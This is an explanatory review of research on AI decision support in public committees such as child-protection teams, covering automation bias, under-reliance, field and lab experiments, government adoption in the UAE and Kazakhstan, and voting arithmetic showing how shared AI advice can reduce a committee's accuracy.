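# Does AI decision support improve committee decisions in public bodies, and when do faster recommendations lead to worse choices?

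## What is being asked, and how can one tell that a committee decided better?

Public bodies make many of their decisions in committees, which here means groups that discuss a case and reach one decision. Parole boards decide who leaves prison early, child-protection teams decide which families to visit, councils vote on budgets, and grant panels choose projects to fund. More and more of these committees have AI decision support, which is software that gives members a score, a recommendation, a summary or a draft but leaves the decision to them.

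Researchers have studied the effects of AI decision support on committees at work, officials who decide alone, and groups of volunteers in a laboratory. Studies of real committees are scarce. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2026) present their trial with child-protection teams as the first comprehensive field experiment in social policy to show gains from human oversight of algorithms.

### One meeting

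In the US county where they ran that trial, three or four teams of social workers meet every weekday morning to review the reports of suspected abuse or neglect that the child-protection hotline has received since the last meeting. Each team has about five members, including at least one supervisor, and can spend only minutes on each family. One member looks up the records, source by source, while another types the main points into a shared document.

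Suppose a child-welfare team must decide whether to send an investigator after a teacher reports a bruise on a seven-year-old's arm. The agency already holds four older reports about the family. Software trained on past child-welfare records rates the chance that the agency will place the child in foster care within two years, and gives him a 17 on a scale from 1 to 20. Teams in that county send an investigator in about 30 per cent of cases.

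The score of 17 could help by summarizing the family's history quickly, which leaves more of those few minutes to discuss the bruise. But it could also end the discussion before anyone mentions it.

### What the software can contribute

The 17 is a risk score, a number that ranks cases by the predicted chance of an outcome. The team still has to decide how high a score justifies a visit. It also has to ask whether risk is the right basis for that decision, because a visit may make little difference to the family at greatest risk and a large difference to a family at lower risk. Grimon and Mills stress that the software predicts the level of risk, while the team needs to know how much a visit would help.

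A recommendation gives the choice without that step. The screen would show "investigate", and a member who disagreed would have to argue against it.

Before a meeting, software may summarise a 200-page case file in one page or draft the paper on which a council will vote. This shapes which facts the members see, and an error in the text can affect the vote even if no one knowingly took advice from a machine.

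A discussion facilitator helps a committee run its conversation but offers no view on the case. For instance, it might collect each member's opinion before anybody speaks, or prompt the chair when someone has been silent for half an hour.

Some boards also give software a seat. If the seat carries a vote, "decision support" is no longer quite the right name, since the software helps make the decision.

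### How people go wrong with advice, and how they gain from it

Six terms recur throughout the research. The examples all come from the imaginary morning meeting.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | Following a computer's output when it is wrong, or missing a problem because the computer did not flag it | The score is 3, so nobody reads the teacher's note and the team overlooks the bruise |
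| Anchoring | Drifting towards the first number or answer one sees, even after further thought | A supervisor who would have put the danger at 8 sees 17, thinks it over and settles on 14 |
| Over-reliance | Accepting AI advice that is wrong | The software recommends closing a case that needs a visit, and the team closes it |
| Under-reliance | Rejecting AI advice that is right | The software recommends a visit the child needs, and the team closes the case because it distrusts software |
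| Selective adherence | Following advice when it fits what one already believes and ignoring it when it does not | A member who suspects the father quotes a high score against him, and would have waved a low one away |
| Complementarity | People and AI together deciding better than either would alone | The software picks up a pattern in the old reports, a social worker knows that a violent partner has moved back in, and the pair choose families better than either could |

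Some of these terms overlap. Automation bias, anchoring and selective adherence are tendencies that can result in over-reliance or under-reliance. Anchoring does no harm when the first number is close to the truth.

Complementarity is a stricter standard than improvement because it requires the team with the software to do better than either the team or the software alone. Suppose a team alone chooses correctly in 70 cases out of 100, the software alone in 80, and the team with the software in 76. The team has improved by six cases, but its result is still below 80, so by this measure the agency would have done better to let the software decide. Testing for complementarity therefore requires a figure for the software alone, which is hard to get. Grimon and Mills could not let the algorithm decide about real families, for legal and practical reasons, so they had to estimate from their data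 how it would have done.

Acceptance rates also don't show how heavily a committee relies on advice. A committee that accepts 95 recommendations in 100 may be lazy, or the software may be right 95 times. Telling these apart requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and that requires some standard for a good decision.

### Five tests of a better decision

The obvious standard for judging a committee's decision is what happened afterwards, such as whether a child came to harm, a released prisoner committed another crime, or a funded project produced anything.

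Decisions are consistent when similar cases get similar answers. The membership of the county's teams changes from day to day, so the people who review a report on Monday may differ from those who review one on Tuesday. A researcher can check consistency by giving the same file to two teams. Agreement alone is weak evidence of a good decision, though, because both teams can be wrong.

Fairness between groups in child protection involves at least two comparisons: how often the agency investigates families from each group, and how often children in each group come to harm. An agency could narrow one gap while widening the other. Grimon and Mills measure both.

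Lawful procedure with reasons requires that the people the law empowers make the decision, weigh the factors the law requires, and give their actual reasons. "The score was 17" is a poor reason to give a family, because the family has no way to respond to it.

A decision is timely if it comes while it can still do some good, so a faster decision is not always a more timely one. If an investigator will set out to see a child tomorrow in any case, the child gains nothing when the team decides in two minutes instead of ten. The value of the eight minutes saved depends on whether the team spends them on a harder case.

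These tests can conflict. Suppose the agency, wanting to be quick and even-handed, adopts a rule that it will visit only families that score 17 or more, and will visit all of them. Two families score 17 on the same morning, and one investigator is free. In one family, according to the caller, a grandmother has just moved in and now looks after the children. In the other, a partner with a history of violence has returned. The software uses old records, so the scores reflect neither fact.

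The rule does well on consistency and timeliness because it treats families with equal scores alike and decides within seconds, even if one family then has to wait for the next free investigator. A team that discussed the two cases would probably send the investigator to the second family first and might leave the grandmother to cope. That would probably lead to better outcomes, but it would take ten minutes and treat two families who both scored 17 differently. The rule could also be unfair to poor families. If schools and police report them more readily, they have longer records and may score higher than richer families whose children are in equal danger, so a fixed cut-off would send investigators to them more often. The rule may also be unlawful wherever a statute requires officials to judge each case on its facts.

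So "the decisions got better" is an incomplete claim until someone adds by which test, and what happened on the others.

### The outcome nobody sees

Outcomes matter most to the people affected, but they are the hardest of the five to measure because a committee never sees what would have happened under the option it rejected.

Suppose a team sends 30 of 100 reports to investigators, who confirm abuse or neglect in 12 of the 30, or 40 per cent. Whether the team selected well depends on the 70 families whom nobody investigated. If investigators would have confirmed abuse or neglect in only 2 of those families, the team chose very well. If they would have confirmed it in 28, which is also 40 per cent, the team did no better than choosing at random. The agency's records look the same in both cases. In the county that Grimon and Mills studied, some of the rejected families get a lighter visit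 or an offer of voluntary services, but the others get no contact and often never learn that anyone reported them.

If a child in one of the 30 families stays safe after a visit, nobody can tell from that case alone whether the visit protected the child or was unnecessary.

A few of the missing outcomes become known later. Grimon and Mills calculate from California investigations between 2014 and 2019 that most children whom agencies confirmed as victims for the first time had an earlier report that nobody investigated. This figure includes only children who were reported again.

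Software built on the same records has the same limitation. The county's tool predicts removal into foster care, a step that depends partly on the agency's discretion. If nobody visits a child or reports the child again, the data will therefore show the child as not removed, whatever happened at home. Grimon and Mills acknowledge the discretion, but consider removal one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own records.

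Researchers can get round this problem in a laboratory by setting tasks with a known answer, but volunteers judging an invented case are not in the same position as a child-protection team. In a field study, Grimon and Mills randomly chose the families for which the team could use the tool, so that the two groups of families were alike on average. They took outcomes from statewide hospital records, which cover children whether or not the agency ever visited them. They could then compare all the children in one group with all the children in the other without knowing which individual rejections were mistakes. They found fewer admissions for injury where teams had the tool. However, hospital records miss much of the neglect that does not bring a child to hospital.

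A parole board that refuses release does not learn how the prisoner would have behaved outside, and a grant panel that turns down a project seldom finds out what the project would have achieved.

### Software in the cabinet room and on the board

Governments are already adopting AI decision support without waiting for these measurements. On 2 September 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that the country's cabinet had started using a system called Cabinet AI Advisor. According to Khaleej Times' *UAE launches 32 AI Cabinet advisers to support government decision-making* (2026), the system's 32 AI assistants analyse policies and legislation, assess their impact, review practice abroad and give recommendations, then help ministers follow up on cabinet decisions. The cabinet also approved a system for issuing decisions with support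 from this adviser and from agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks largely by itself.

The adviser is part of a larger programme. In April the state news agency, WAM, reported that the government aims to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years (*Mohammed bin Rashid renames Ministerial Development Council*, 2026). The UAE unveiled another platform, FedAI, in late November (The National, *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'*, 2026).

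Sheikh Mohammed said the adviser's goal was "faster and more accurate decisions". Speed is easy to check, but checking accuracy would require comparing decisions made with and without the adviser, and a cabinet rarely decides the same thing twice. The Emirati specialists in WAM's *Emirati experts* (2026) expected the system to bring broader evidence and quicker analysis, and said it would not replace ministers' judgement. One of them, Sultan AlRaeesi, wanted it to be accompanied by clear rules on transparency, validation and accountability. All of them were taking part in a national experts programme, so their comments are a sympathetic forecast rather than an evaluation.

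Samruk-Kazyna, the sovereign wealth fund that holds many of Kazakhstan's state companies, has had software on its board of directors since 26 September 2025. The fund's announcement, *First in the Region* (2025), describes SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) as a "digital independent member" that has voting rights and analyses regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. SKAI first took part in a board meeting that October, chaired by the prime minister, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025).

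SKAI's voting record so far is a poor test of whether it improves the board's decisions. It attended six of the seven board meetings held between its election and the end of 2025, according to *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a chapter of the Samruk-Kazyna fund's annual report. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) reports that Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's managing director for digitalisation, told a briefing that the software produces an opinion on each of the three to seven items on an agenda and votes on that basis. It had voted in favour of practically every item, as had the other members, so its votes on those items did not change the results. Its written opinions may have changed a director's mind beforehand, but the votes cannot show whether they did.

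The annual report shows that the average number of items per meeting fell from nine in 2019 to four in 2025, which the fund takes to mean that the board considers each item in more depth. But the board may simply have spread a similar agenda over more remote ballots. The same table shows that it dealt with 88 items in 2019 and 79 in 2025, while the number of meetings rose from 10 to 21. Absentee meetings, in which directors vote without coming together, rose from 4 to 16 and account for the whole of that increase.

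The fund wants to use AI well beyond one seat. Kazakhstan Today's *"Самұрық-Қазына" АҚ бірыңғай корпоративтік ЖИ экожүйесін дамытуда* reported that Nurlan Zhakupov, then the fund's chief executive, told a government meeting that AI would play a part in 70 per cent of management decisions within two years. On 1 December 2026 the government put Zhenis Kassymbek in charge of the fund. President Tokayev, who demanded sweeping reform the same day, complained of bureaucracy, conflicts of interest in procurement and ineffective boards of directors, according to Kemelova (2026), in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*. His complaint was about the management of the whole holding and is not evidence for or against SKAI.

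SKAI's right to hold its seat is disputed. TASS's *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* quotes a reply from Kazakhstan's financial regulator, which an association of minority shareholders published in January 2026. The regulator wrote that under the law on joint-stock companies only a natural person can be a board member, and that this applies to every such company, including state-owned ones. It added that an independent director must have professional judgement and bear personal and fiduciary responsibility. This is a regulator's interpretation of the law, not a court ruling, but if it is correct, SKAI's vote fails the test of lawful procedure however good its opinions are.

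Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* web page still listed the SKAI software as a member in late August 2026. The fund's sustainability report for 2025 (Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*) also includes SKAI among the board's eight members, but not among its four independent directors, despite the wording of the original announcement. In spring 2026, Kazinform's *ەربولات دوسايەۆ «سامۇرىق-قازىنا» ديرەكتورلار كەڭەسىنەن شىعارىلدى* (2026) put the board at six people and named them all, without SKAI. After one more person joined in April, the stock exchange's notice of the change, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026), gave the board as "eight people", which is correct only if SKAI is counted.

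## How often do people follow wrong advice from a computer?

In most experiments on advice from computers, one person decides alone. That is true of nearly all the evidence in this section, which comes mainly from members of the public, civil servants, pathologists, and people who work in recruitment and banking. There is no single rate at which they follow wrong advice, because the figure depends on what the researchers count as wrong and which cases they include in the total. The opposite mistake, under-reliance, is also common.

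### The teacher with the lowest score

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, asked people in the Netherlands to act as board members of a secondary school that could keep two of the three teachers it had taken on for a trial period. For each teacher, participants saw a short written assessment by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The researchers told a random half that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and the rest that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores had proved 95 per cent accurate.

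One teacher scored 4 and the others scored 6 and 8, but the negative written assessment always belonged to one of the higher-scoring teachers, so participants had to decide which source to believe. Members of the public were a sensible choice for the first two experiments because Dutch school boards include parents and other lay volunteers. For the third, the researchers surveyed civil servants from ministries, municipalities, the police and other public bodies.

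| Experiment | Participants | Dismissed the lowest scorer when an algorithm gave the score | Dismissed the lowest scorer when consultants gave the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2020 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| March 2020 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| February 2021 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

In every group, more than three-quarters of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written assessment instead. The small differences between the algorithm and the consultants in the first two experiments could easily be due to chance, and in the third the algorithm had less influence than the consultants. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc report finding no automation bias.

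Their conclusion depends on counting automation bias only where people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert who gives the same advice. This isolates the effect of the computer well, but a school that has just dismissed a capable teacher may not care whether the same advice from a consultant would also have misled it. The broader definition needs no comparison with human advice, so the relevant figure is the share of members of the public who sided with the algorithm against the written evidence, roughly one in nine.

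Even then, nobody can say that those people were mistaken, because the teachers were fictional and had no later performance against which to check either source. A participant who took the 95 per cent seriously had a decent reason to trust the score. On that reading, the large majority who overrode it made the error, and the experiment recorded a great deal of under-reliance.

### Before and after a scandal

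The second experiment also tested for selective adherence, which studies of risk scores in American courts had found hints of. For some participants, the researchers changed the surname of the lowest-scoring teacher from a typical Dutch one to El Amrani, a common surname among Dutch citizens of Moroccan background. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3 per cent of those who saw the Moroccan name dismissed her, compared with 8.6 per cent of those who saw the Dutch one.

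This evidence is weaker than it looks. The gap is statistically significant (p = 0.042, below the usual limit of 0.05) only if the test counts just gaps in the direction the researchers predicted. Counting both directions gives p = 0.083. Most of the gap also came from participants who believed that consultants had produced the scores (12.9 against 6.2 per cent). Among those who believed that an algorithm had produced them, the figures were 11.6 and 10.6 per cent. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had expected the algorithm to make the problem worse, because it might make prejudice seem objective, but they found no sign of that.

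The civil servants showed the opposite pattern. They were less likely to dismiss the lowest-scoring teacher when she had the Moroccan name (5.0 per cent against 8.3 per cent). They also trusted the algorithm less than they trusted the consultants, as the table shows.

Respondents answered the survey in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authority had picked out benefit claims for closer checks using a learning algorithm that included nationality among its criteria. Officials then examined those claims by hand, but the data protection authority ruled that their investigations were also discriminatory. The victims, many of them families with dual nationality, were falsely accused of fraud and had to repay as much as tens of thousands of euros.

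Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination and faulty algorithms. A third of the respondents brought it up themselves when asked for an example of a public body using algorithms. Among the 498 who had not known that public bodies use algorithms, the gap was smaller, at 6.9 per cent for the algorithm and 8.8 per cent for the consultants, and could be due to chance. That fits the explanation, but a real difference is also harder to detect in a smaller group.

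The survey panel has links to the Dutch government, so some civil servants may instead have given the answer that would look best to an employer. Professional training might also protect them from prejudice, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc doubt this because other research has found discrimination among trained officials. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations because it has no similar group of civil servants who answered before the scandal. It also cannot show how long any new caution lasted.

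### How far a number pulls an estimate

A participant who must dismiss one of three teachers either follows the score or doesn't. When the answer is a number, people can go part of the way towards the advice, and researchers measure anchoring by how far they go:

weight on the AI = (final estimate − own estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − own estimate)

The supervisor in the earlier example would have put the danger to a child at 8, saw the software's 17 and settled on 14. She moved six points out of a possible nine, so her weight on the AI was 0.67. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the number, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. The same relation can be turned round to show how the two estimates combine:

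final estimate = (weight on own estimate × own estimate) + (weight on AI estimate × AI estimate)

For the supervisor, that is 0.33 × 8 + 0.67 × 17 = 14. With many people and many cases, researchers use regression to find the pair of weights that best fits all the final estimates. The weights then need not add to 1, and the equation also includes a constant and an allowance for people who habitually guess high or low.

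In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 28 pathology experts, nearly all practising pathologists. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate on screen. They judged half the images under a ten-second countdown, which seems to have made them rely on the AI somewhat more. The AI, a working detection model, did very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

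Overall, the experts gave a weight of 0.55 to their own earlier estimates and 0.44 to the AI's. The experts' average error fell from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7 without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it.

The result looks worse when estimates are judged by whether they put the sample in the right category. One method of DNA testing needs at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25 per cent as the true figure. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with AI, the expert crossed that line to agree with the AI. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38. Those 38 cases are about 7 per cent of all the estimates made with AI, close to the 6 to 11 per cent in earlier medical studies. But the 560 estimates include many in which the AI was right and so could not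 have misled the expert. The rate must have been higher among cases in which the expert's own judgement was right and the AI was wrong.

Rosbach and colleagues then separated the cases by whose estimate had been closer to the truth. When the AI's estimate was closer, the weight on it was 0.74 and the weight on the expert's own estimate was 0.26. When the AI's estimate was further away, the weights were 0.30 and 0.64. So the experts seem to have distinguished good advice from bad, but imperfectly.

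A weight of 0.30 can be enough to move an expert's estimate across the 25 per cent line. Suppose the expert's own estimate is 20 per cent and the AI's is 40. The regression equation predicts a final answer of about 36 if the AI's estimate is the better one and about 27 if it is the worse one. If the true figure is 15, moving to 27 takes the expert from the right category to the wrong one. But moving to 27 is an improvement if the true figure is 26, even though the expert's 20 was closer than the AI's 40. Giving some weight to the worse of two estimates can help when the two err in opposite directions.

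Another weakness of the split by quality is that nobody repeated the task without AI. The expert's first estimate and the AI's estimate are both estimates of the true percentage in an image, which is the same in both rounds. Even if an expert had not seen the AI's estimates in the second round, the new answers would still have tended to resemble them, and the regression would have attributed some influence to the AI.

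Sorting the cases by whether the AI turned out to be closer to the truth makes this worse. Some cases count as "AI closer" because the expert's first guess was unusually bad. A second guess would tend to be nearer the truth, and so often nearer the AI's answer, even without advice. Where the AI was further away, the first guess was often unusually good, so the second was likely to be closer to it. Part of the gap between 0.74 and 0.30 would therefore appear even if the experts couldn't recognise bad advice. Random variation between guesses may also explain a few of the 38 overturned judgements, where an expert's estimates were around 25 per cent and happened to fall on the other side the second time. Practice could explain some of the fall in average error, since the round with AI always came second.

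Researchers could measure the size of these effects by adding a comparison group that makes both sets of estimates without AI. To test whether experts can spot bad advice, they could also randomly assign experts to see either a right or a wrong AI estimate for the same image.

### Good advice that people turn down

Adjusting an estimate towards advice is often right. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving about halfway is generally reasonable when the advice is honest and independent of one's own estimate, whereas people in advice experiments move only about 30 per cent of the way on average. By that standard the pathologists did fairly well. More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less, which protects them from its errors but may also lead them to dismiss correct advice. According to Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024), people tend to underuse algorithmic recommendations,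 though they sometimes rely on them too much.

An experiment at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre measured the losses from relying too little on AI advice. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminates. They first asked 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. The applicants added up numbers under a time limit and decided how much to repay someone who had lent them money.

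The team used the results to train two types of prediction model. The "generic" type used gender and nationality, and gave better grades to men and, to a lesser extent, to Germans. The "fair" type left out both. Then 1,411 recruitment and banking professionals each made twelve choices between two applicants. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. One group chose without AI, another with the fair AI and a third with the generic AI. The researchers warned the third group that relying on its AI could lead them to discriminate.

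The professionals followed both AIs very little, and the fair one no more than the discriminatory one. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more than chance. The professionals earned no more than the group without an AI, though most would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation from either AI.

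Someone might reasonably give up money to avoid discriminating, so rejecting the generic AI was not necessarily an error. But a wish to avoid discriminating cannot explain why participants gave the fair AI so little weight. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias.

The generic AI, which was discriminatory, still did harm. Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. With the fair AI that preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they favoured men. A weak but consistent influence can change the overall result even when people ignore most recommendations, so a low acceptance rate does not prove that human oversight is working.

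The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. The professionals' own stated preferences also affected their choices, to the same extent in all three groups. This result is evidence against Gaudeul and colleagues' earlier concern that people might use even unbiased advice to discriminate more precisely.

It is unclear how far this reluctance carries over to real work. The professionals knew six facts about each applicant and had met none of them, while a recruiter who has interviewed an applicant may have good reasons to distrust software that lacks information from the interview. In follow-up discussions with 13 of the participants, some doubted that an AI could grade interviews at all. They also asked for guidance on when to override it and for feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well, since it is hard to learn when to trust the advice without such feedback.

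The EU's AI Act requires human oversight as a safeguard for fundamental rights. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that having a person check the AI's suggestions is not a sufficient safeguard. It calls for clear rules on overriding the AI and continuous monitoring of outcomes.

### Would the AI have done better alone?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that reported results for people alone, AI alone and people with AI. The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so the analysis mostly covers older systems.

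They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

The loss was concentrated in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). In tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, people and AI together did better than either alone (g = 0.19), but there were so few results that the true effect could be zero. It mattered more whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both when people alone were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

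Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people using the AI 69 per cent. When classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent, and people using the AI 90 per cent.

The hotel result shows that people can improve with an AI's help and still rely on it too little. A review is either fake or genuine, so a person who sees the AI's answer can only keep it or reverse it, and a reversal either corrects an error or spoils a right answer. People did 14 points better than they would have done alone but four points worse than the AI, so they must have spoiled more answers than they corrected. With the birds, most reversals corrected errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people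 who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That is plausible, but their analysis compares different experiments and does not test it directly.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find, read and combine 420 papers, almost all of them new to the analysis. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but again did worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The two sets of experiments cover different tasks and their confidence intervals overlap, so the results don't show that the combination has become less effective since 2023.

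In the newer experiments, people and AI together did better when each handled different parts of the task. In most decision experiments, the AI gives a complete answer and a person then accepts or rejects it. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI gave explanations, although the 2024 analysis found no significant effect of explanations. Both findings are exploratory, because experiments that divided the work or supplied explanations may have differed in other ways.

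The researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage of the AI agents' work, so errors may remain. The results vary widely between experiments and combine gains in speed, accuracy and creative quality. Most important, only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons include a score for the AI alone, so the rest cannot show whether people and AI together do better than either alone.

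## Why might a committee react to AI advice differently from one person?

A person who is right 70 per cent of the time gains by copying an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time. Five such people who decide by majority vote can lose by copying it, because their majority may already be right more often than the AI. This follows from the arithmetic of voting. Discussion among members could deepen the loss or reverse it, but the evidence on discussion comes mainly from laboratory groups that had no AI, so applying it to AI advice is a prediction.

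### Five opinions against one

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the first jury theorem. It applies to an odd-numbered group that chooses between two options by majority vote. If every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right and their errors are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the members' votes to independent tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth.

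Suppose five members must decide whether to send an investigator to a family, and each is right 70 per cent of the time. The majority is right when three, four or five of them are:

- three right: 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.309
- four right: 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 = 0.360
- five right: 0.7⁵ = 0.168

The 10 and the 5 count the ways that exactly three or exactly four of the five members can be right. The terms add up to 0.837, so the committee is right 83.7 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for one member. The improvement comes entirely from members making their mistakes in different cases, where the others can outvote them.

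### When all five see the same AI

The next, illustrative calculation leaves out discussion among members. It assumes that an AI is right 75 per cent of the time and that its errors are unrelated to the members' own. Each member, independently of the others, copies the AI half the time and otherwise votes on his or her own judgement.

When the AI is right, each vote is right with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85, and a majority of five such votes is right 97.3 per cent of the time. When the AI is wrong, each vote is right with probability 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, and the majority is right only 23.5 per cent of the time. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives:

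0.75 × 0.973 + 0.25 × 0.235 = 0.789

The average member's accuracy has risen from 70 to 72.5 per cent, but the committee's has fallen from 83.7 to 78.9 per cent. A wrong answer from the AI sways several members at once, leaving too few independent votes to outweigh theirs.

If *a* is the AI's accuracy, the committee breaks even when *a* × 0.973 + (1 − *a*) × 0.235 = 0.837, which gives *a* = 0.815. With half copying, the AI must be right about 81.5 per cent of the time to do no harm, so an AI that is more accurate than every member can still make the committee's decisions worse.

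Now suppose that the members vote before they see the AI's answer, and use it only to settle a 3–2 split. Four or five members are right in 52.8 per cent of cases, and the AI plays no part in those. The vote splits 3–2 in another 44.1 per cent, and the AI settles three-quarters of these correctly:

0.528 + 0.441 × 0.75 = 0.859

If a committee splits 3–2, it should follow an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time, because a 3–2 majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, no more often than one member alone. The committee should not let the AI overrule a 4–1 majority, which is right 93 per cent of the time, or a unanimous one, which is right 99 per cent of the time.

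The damage comes from members sharing one adviser rather than from taking advice. If each member copied a different AI half the time, and each AI was right 75 per cent of the time with errors unrelated to the others', each member would again be right 72.5 per cent of the time. But the majority's accuracy would rise to 86.8 per cent.

| How the committee uses AI | Each member's vote is right | The committee is right |
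|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 70% | 83.7% |
| Each member copies the same AI half the time | 72.5% | 78.9% |
| Every member always copies the same AI | 75% | 75% |
| Each member copies a different, independent AI half the time | 72.5% | 86.8% |
| Members vote first and the AI settles 3–2 splits | 70% | 85.9% |

Estlund (1994), in *Opinion leaders, independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, argued that under certain conditions, deferring to opinion leaders can make members more competent without breaking their independence, and so make the group more competent too. He was responding to writers who thought that influence always ruins a jury.

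Independent AIs may be hard to find, though. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured how errors correlate between openly available models from different families. With most of those correlations, a majority vote among infinitely many agents, each right 80 per cent of the time, would still have between 21 and 90 per cent of a single agent's error rate.

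### How much copying is too much

The committee whose members copy the AI half the time is a version of the "opinion leader" model, in which each member copies an outside leader, who has no vote, with a fixed probability π. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) converts π into the ordinary correlation between two members' votes. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the members, the correlation is π², because the leader links two votes only when both members copy, which happens with probability π × π. Copying half the time therefore produces a correlation of 0.25.

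Adding members also stops protecting a committee from the AI's errors once members copy the AI too often. When the AI is wrong, a member who copies it with probability π, and is right 70 per cent of the time unaided, votes correctly with probability (1 − π) × 0.7. This stays above one half only while π is below about 29 per cent, which agrees with the general limit that Karge gives. Above that limit, a very large committee reproduces the AI's answer. A committee of 101 independent members would almost certainly be right, but if each member copied the AI half the time, the committee would be right 75 per cent of the time.

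Real people may copy the AI less often than this example assumes, and more selectively. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 individual judgements from ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and the detection of false news. People adopted the AI's answer 34 per cent of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and 20 per cent of the time when it disagreed and was wrong. At those rates, each vote in the five-member example is right with probability 0.80 when the AI is right and 0.56 when it is wrong. The committee is then right 86.1 per cent of the time, which is better than without AI.

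So the loss in the illustration isn't inevitable. But the 86.1 per cent figure depends on wrong advice misleading each member independently. If a plausible mistake that misleads one member usually misleads the rest, the committee would do worse.

Berger and colleagues also used these judgements to simulate a procedure in which one person and the AI decide separately and a second person settles any disagreement. This procedure was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who had received the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, however, the procedure did about 12 points worse than those people, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. Nobody in these datasets discussed a case with a colleague.

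### Errors that members already share

The figure of 83.7 per cent is too high for real committees, because their members were not fully independent even before AI. A secret ballot stops one vote from influencing another, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that votes with a common cause can still be wrong together. Five people who read the same misleading file are likely to make the same mistake. An AI summary that goes to everyone is another common cause, even if nobody mentions it.

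*Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) measured how often people were wrong about the same items in three large datasets. When people labelled photographs, three people all got the same picture wrong 39 times as often as they would have if their errors had been independent. The figure was 2.7 times both for judging emotions in video clips and for forecasting world events.

The forecasters are most like a committee. Those who had received the same training shared no more errors than those with different training. But pairs on the same team, who could see each other's forecasts, were wrong together 1.15 times as often as pairs from different teams. This fits the idea that a shared source of information spreads errors more than a shared method does. However, team membership may not have been random, so the teams may have differed in other ways.

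If committee members already share many errors, AI advice can do less to reduce the independence of their judgments and may even add an independent view. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people's decisions resembled other people's more than a machine's. AI advice might then be the most distinct opinion available to a committee, provided that members form their own views before they hear it.

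Members can also mistake repetition for confirmation. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows mathematically that useful AI advice can make people's decisions worse if they treat it as independent of what they already know. In the imaginary morning meeting, a social worker reads four old reports about the family and then sees a score of 17. If the software based that score largely on the same reports, she has counted them twice. In a committee, five people may do this and then treat each other's alarm as further evidence.

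The committee will not always know that its members share a source. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a single authoritative source that many forecasters consult privately. If three grant reviewers each go home and ask the same chatbot about an application, their views could look like three independent opinions when the committee meets.

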